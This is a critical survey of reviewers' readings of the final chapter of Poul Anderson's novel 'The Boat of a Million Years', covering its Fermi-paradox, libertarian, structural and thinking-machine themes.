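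Anderson had used the idea before. Poul Anderson Appreciation quotes a character in his story "Recruiting Nation" who claims that "Americans are descended from the failures of Europe" and that the settlers of the asteroids descend from the failures of Earth. The starship in that story carries cranks, crooks and third-raters. Shackley still finds it strange that Hanno, a typical Anderson hero in most respects, places himself in a line of creatures who couldn't compete.

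Hanno's argument is flawed because he counts only the outcasts who succeeded. For every fish that founded a line of land animals, a great many died on the mud and left no descendants. The novel has its own example in the reservation for mortals that Wanderer visited. Its people are atavisms if anyone is, they have rejected the comfortable majority, and they are dying out. Outcasts may be common among those who begin something new, but being an outcast is still a poor predictor of who will.

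Some of the cases also don't show what Hanno wants. Shackley suggests that the first fish on land may simply have learned to survive when the tide stranded them, which would make their move a lucky accident rather than the result of losing a competition. The voyage to America began a new stage for the Europeans who made it, but it ended one for Wanderer's people, who already lived there. Hanno fought to soften that conquest in the nineteenth century, so it is odd that he cites the voyage as an encouraging precedent. The Survivors at least treat the Ithagene as neighbours.

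Unlike most pioneers, the Survivors have help. The Alloi value human company and intend to go with them to an Earth-like planet that the Survivors plan to settle. Once the colony has a large population, it can send out ships of its own. One speaker hopes that in time "we will meet the postbiotics as equals", and the speakers go on to wonder whether humans and their allies might even be more than equals. They would hardly match the machines in mathematics, so the hope makes more sense if it means that a living civilisation could spread as widely as the machines, choose its own aims, and have something to tell them that they had not already found out.

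An Allos gives the hope some support by guessing that humans, who are hasty and impatient, might cross and unite the galaxy in less than a million years. This is possible at an average of about a tenth of the speed of light, including stops. But living explorers have had longer than that and are still only scattered ships, so humans would have to be very different from everyone who has tried before. The Alloi have met only eight humans, all of whom had chosen to leave home.

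## How have reviewers read the ending?

Greg Costikyan, a writer and game designer, made the fullest early case for the ending in the July 1990 issue of Reason, an American libertarian magazine. He thought that Anderson, who often wrote about freedom, was writing this time about the long-term history of humanity. Three quarters of the novel is about how people who never aged would have survived the past. Costikyan argued that as the dates get later, it becomes a book about how technology changes people as well as their customs. People whose lives are short and hard worry about staying alive, and it isn't obvious what they will care about once survival is easy.

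Anderson sets his last chapter in a time when nobody needs to strive, which Costikyan expected to come unless civilisation collapses. By 1990, Costikyan wrote, people already knew how to free everyone on the planet from hunger, and only cultural and governmental barriers stood in the way. Technology had created new dangers, especially to the environment, but he thought only more technology could remove them.

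Costikyan then connected this future to the puzzle of the missing aliens, often called the Fermi paradox. Intelligent life has probably arisen many times in the galaxy, and at least one species should have learned to travel between the stars and had plenty of time to spread everywhere. Yet radio telescopes pick up no messages, and space probes have found no trace of visitors. Only a mature civilisation has the technology to explore the galaxy, but such a civilisation also has no wants and no fear of death. Costikyan ended by asking what this tells us about such civilisations and our own future. He hinted that they lose the wish to explore at about the time they become able to.

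The novel supports only part of Costikyan's explanation. A few ships have been exploring its galaxy for a million and a half years without anyone on Earth noticing, so a quiet sky is weaker evidence about old civilisations than Costikyan supposed. Anderson also gives reasons for staying home that have nothing to do with comfort, such as the long wait for reports. The explanation fits the future Earth better, since people there could easily build starships but hardly anyone wants to board one.

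Costikyan's best point explains why the historical chapters take up so much of the book. Anderson wanted to portray a civilisation unlike any that has existed, and readers needed characters they could understand, so he gave them eight people who grew up when life was still a struggle. Costikyan calls these Survivors "proxies for ourselves", and through them readers see that humanity may become something they would hardly call human. The drawback is that readers see the new society only through people who cannot settle in it, and never through someone like Aliyat's friend Fiera, who enjoys it.

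In the summer of 1990, Varga recommended Costikyan's review to readers of *Prometheus*, the Libertarian Futurist Society's newsletter. Some of the society's advisory members had found the novel fascinating but could not see why anyone had nominated it for a libertarian prize. Varga answered that its libertarianism lies in how the immortals live, but agreed that Anderson's main concern was instead what happens to people when technology solves all their problems. She thought this deserved the attention of futurists who want to remove the barriers to a better society, since the last chapter imagines what might follow if they succeeded.

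### A tribute to Heinlein

Konkin, in the same issue of *Prometheus*, considered the novel's politics central. He read it as a homage to Robert Heinlein, who wrote repeatedly about very long lives, in *Methuselah's Children*, *Time Enough for Love* and *To Sail Beyond the Sunset*. Konkin called Hanno "a walking, talking Heinlein" and pointed out that Hanno's last mortal mistress remarks on the likeness. He also noted that Svoboda's name means liberty, and that Aliyat makes her living from prostitution, which he called the world's oldest black-market profession.

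Other readers have noticed the book's resemblance to Heinlein's work without caring much about the politics. On the Goodreads page for the Spanish edition, *La nave de un millón de años*, Bradley (November 2015) took the book as a send-off for Heinlein, who had died the year before it came out, and was moved to tears. Lyn (April 2019) noticed that Anderson was 63 when he published it and that Heinlein was 66 when *Time Enough for Love* appeared, and wondered whether old age had made both men think about living on. It may have, but both had taken up the subject when they were young. Heinlein was 34 when a magazine first published *Methuselah's Children*, and Anderson was about 30 when he published "What Shall It Profit?", a story in which immortality is possible only deep underground, away from all radiation.

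Konkin argued that Anderson doesn't need characters who preach, because the novel's whole world is built on libertarian assumptions. The libertarian doesn't always win the debate, but events prove him right. Konkin compared Anderson to Anderson's own merchant hero Nicholas van Rijn, who lets a customer win the small points while he makes the big sale. Costikyan also praised Anderson for avoiding political diatribes.

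Several readers objected to the politics of the 1975 chapter. Carey, reviewing the 2004 edition, called Hanno "a remarkably predictable libertarian" in that chapter and Senator Moriarty a cartoon. Mal Warwick on Books, in an otherwise glowing review, objects that no American senator has ever been pro-Communist, as Moriarty seems to be. Allen, on Goodreads in July 2008, gave up on the book at about this point and so never reached the part set in the future. Paul Shackley's account in *Section 3 Revisited* is the fairest. Hanno wants to pay only enough tax to maintain and defend the country, while Wanderer wants the government to deal with human need, scientific research and the damage to nature. Shackley, who agrees with Wanderer, thinks Anderson gives both men reasons and usually lets the reader see which side he favours.

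The last chapter is a better test of Konkin's claim than the quarrels of 1975, and it doesn't support him. Hanno gets his starship from a panel of specialists, out of resources that belong to everyone, then overrules his companions about where it goes. A reader who favoured generous public planning could find as much support in these events as a libertarian could. The politics may also have mattered less to the book's early readers than these reviews suggest, because Costikyan, Varga and Konkin were all writing for libertarian publications.

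### Who is still human?

Konkin admired an earlier Anderson novel, *The Winter of the World*, but felt that Anderson spoiled it by revealing that its model of a free person was no longer human. He thought *The Boat of a Million Years* came "perilously close" to the same mistake, since its heroes have little fear of death and none of old age, but that the final chapter saved it. In his account, ordinary people acquire an artificial immortality and choose to give up their humanity, abandoning outward life for pure subjective consciousness. This leaves the Survivors as the "sole repository" of human values, among which he counted the colonisation of space.

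Konkin's description goes much further than the novel, in which people still climb lunar cliffs for pleasure and send robots to the stars. Fiera, who plans to have yet another body, has hardly lost interest in the physical world. The closest passage to Konkin's description, near the end of the book, is about other civilisations, whose surviving members have usually turned inward. Konkin seems to have assumed that Earth would follow the same pattern. But Earth's future may be different. Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Futures Reassess Pasts II* (2016) and the posts archived with it suggest that humanity might join the interstellar community once it hears from the Alloi.

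Others besides the Survivors keep these values too. The Alloi have left colonists on a planet with rainbow-coloured rings, so humans are not alone in wanting to settle new worlds. On Earth, the mortals on the reservation grow old and raise families much as people always have, and they have a better claim than Hanno to be preserving human life as it was. Konkin also stressed that nearly all the Survivors' children are born mortal, which he took to mean that the Survivors carry humanity to the stars. But by then anyone can choose not to age, and parents who have buried their children for centuries would be unlikely to keep the treatment from the next ones.

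Tertulia Moderna's *Book Review* (2026) is by someone who bought the novel when it was new and reread it more than thirty years later. The reviewer calls its future "rather depressing" and finds it a paradox that the immortals are the most recognisably human people left. They are recognisable to readers today because they still want work, neighbours and discoveries, but this does not mean that everyone else has stopped being human.

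Some reviewers read the ending more simply, as a search for somewhere to belong. An April 2001 review on SFBook explains the Survivors' decision to go on a journey only by their difficulty fitting in. always1957, on Worlds Without End in February 2012, writes that they also seem to have no purpose in the new world. Mal Warwick picks out a line in which they call themselves "dinosaurs, left over in the age of mammals". Anderson reverses this image before the end, when Hanno takes comfort from the example of the early mammals. In *Poul Anderson's THE BOAT OF A MILLION YEARS*, a review posted to Usenet in June 1991, Paul Teich wrote that the book closes with "a startling hypothesis about evolution", probably referring to Hanno's speech. He liked the ending but warned that some readers might find it too neatly wrapped up.

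Fantasy Literature's *The Boat of a Million Years by Poul Anderson* reads the book differently, as saying that people crave lasting relationships more than life itself and suffer when they lose them. This fits the historical chapters, in which the immortals outlive every husband, wife and child, but it doesn't explain the last chapter. On the future Earth nobody has to lose a friend to old age, so if death had been the main obstacle to lasting relationships, Aliyat and Patulcius ought to be happier there than ever. Instead, Aliyat sits in one room with a copy of a dead city, and Patulcius learns that people's groupings keep changing.

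### Does the last chapter belong in the book?

In November 1989 *Publishers Weekly* described the book as a set of linked stories, the last of them about the future. Later readers have found it harder to accept that chapter as one more story. BigEnk, on Worlds Without End in May 2025, had already grown tired of working out a new period and new characters every thirty pages or so. He found the last hundred pages "a total shift", with more continuity than anything before them but too little space to make use of it. He judged the book a well-written historical novel with some science fiction "stapled to the end".

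Juho Pohjalainen, on Goodreads in February 2022, described the problem more exactly. He saw two decent books, one about immortals hiding in history and the other about explorers in space, and could not see how either served the other. He thought the history was far too long as preparation for the voyage, which needed only a chapter or two, while the voyage was very long for an epilogue and started plots of its own. He added that the heroes' immortality hardly matters by then, since everybody has it, and that Anderson could have crewed the ship with any citizens tired of a world without challenges.

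Costikyan's idea of the Survivors as proxies explains why Anderson needed them for the voyage. Very few people on the new Earth want to travel to the stars in person, so the crew had to have grown up before it existed. But this would justify a short lead-up better than eighteen chapters. Pohjalainen also complained that little in the story foreshadows space. The first scene does so more than he allowed, because Hanno talks of sailing beyond the world, and in 1975 Hanno still misses having a deck under his feet. But these hints all concern Hanno, and there are almost none for the other seven Survivors.

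In *Hugo Nominees*, a survey of the awards for 1990, Jo Walton (2011) describes the novel as being about immortals who live through history hoping eventually to reach the stars. This avoids the difficulty by making the voyage their aim from the start. It would also give the book a single plot, but it fits Hanno at most. Patulcius wanted a desk job and Tu Shan wanted village life, and neither thought of leaving Earth while he could still have what he wanted there.

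Shackley has defended the last chapter for years against friends who disliked it, and his defence has changed. In 2012 he suggested on Poul Anderson Appreciation that Anderson could have published it separately, as a 145-page sequel. The next day he added that the story would then have needed another conclusion in the present, because the 1975 chapter only prepares for what follows. In May 2015 he argued that Anderson had followed the science fiction writers of the 1940s and 1950s, who often built books out of magazine stories, even though only one chapter of this book had run in a magazine. He concluded that readers should take each part as it comes, and that "the entire work is about living with change."

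On its own, that last phrase could be used to justify almost any added chapter, since any chapter would contain some change. Shackley's notes on the individual chapters contain a better argument. Wanderer, then called Deathless, is the shaman of a people who are taking up the horse. Riding makes them richer, but he opposes it because he knows the changes of birth, death and the seasons and has no experience of inventions that alter how everyone lives. He gives up looking for omens because "The future has become too strange", and when his people choose the new way he walks off alone. In the last chapter he leaves again, this time by starship with seven companions. Both times a new technology makes life easier for nearly everybody and leaves no place for him.

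The parallel shows that the ending grows out of the earlier chapters, but not that Anderson needed so many of them. Shackley's way of rereading the book suggests that the last chapter is only loosely connected to the rest. When he posted *Questions About Thule* on Poul Anderson Appreciation in January 2025, he was rereading that chapter first, as an independent novel of star travel. He planned to go back to the beginning afterwards and look at the characters again, knowing where they were going.

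Readers also disagree about which part of the last chapter fails. Carey was bored by the future Earth, which she called a "non-story", but enjoyed the chapter more when the immortals met the aliens. BigEnk thought Anderson spent too long on the ship's technical details, while Teich praised him for avoiding technology in favour of plot and character. Justo Martiañez, writing on Goodreads in May 2025, found the whole chapter confusing and too short for everything in it, and finished without understanding what had become of the Earth. Shackley admires the same density and has compared the novel to a summary of fifty others.

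Martiañez has a point, since Anderson gives the future Earth about half as many pages as the events of 1975, although the future pages have to explain why eight people would leave their planet for good. Carey's preference for the aliens is understandable, but without the dull society the eight would have no reason to leave. Most reviewers who call for cuts want them in the middle of the book. Aletheia, writing on Goodreads in September 2024, loved the ending and would have cut nine tenths of the text between it and the opening.

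A Goodreads reviewer in August 2016 concluded, like Shackley, that Anderson's message is constant change, but advised people to read only the last five or ten pages. About 5,200 people have rated the novel on the site, and 65 per cent of them gave it four or five stars. Those ratings cover the whole book, so they don't show what readers thought of the last chapter.

### The missing machines

Few reviewers mention thinking machines. Costikyan and Varga write about technology in general, by which they mean the end of hunger, ageing and toil, and Konkin attributes the inward turn to people's free choice. In discussing the future, *Publishers Weekly* and Fantasy Literature focus on longer life, and Walton focuses on reaching the stars. Carey calls the Earth of the last chapter "AI-controlled" without elaborating. Oleksandr Zholud, on Goodreads in April 2021, calls it a "tech singularity future",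 meaning a time when machine intelligence has surpassed human intelligence, but doesn't elaborate either.

Unlike the other reviewers, Shackley treats the relation between living and artificial minds as one of the chapter's main subjects. In posts on Poul Anderson Appreciation in May 2015, he describes it as the start of a theme that Anderson developed in his books of the following decade. He is also the only one who quotes the passage on what usually becomes of civilisations and argues with it.

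Leaving out the machines weakens Costikyan's reading in particular. He asks what people become when they no longer need to strive, but rich people have not needed to for centuries, and some of them took up science or government because there was useful work to do. On Anderson's Earth, a machine has already finished physics, and Patulcius cannot find anything to administer. Reviewers may have passed over this because Anderson puts his main account of the machines within five pages of the end, which a reviewer who dislikes spoilers would not discuss. The age of the reviews is a weaker explanation, because BigEnk and Tertulia Moderna don't mention the machines either, and they were writing in 2025 and 2026, when millions of people used artificial intelligence every day.
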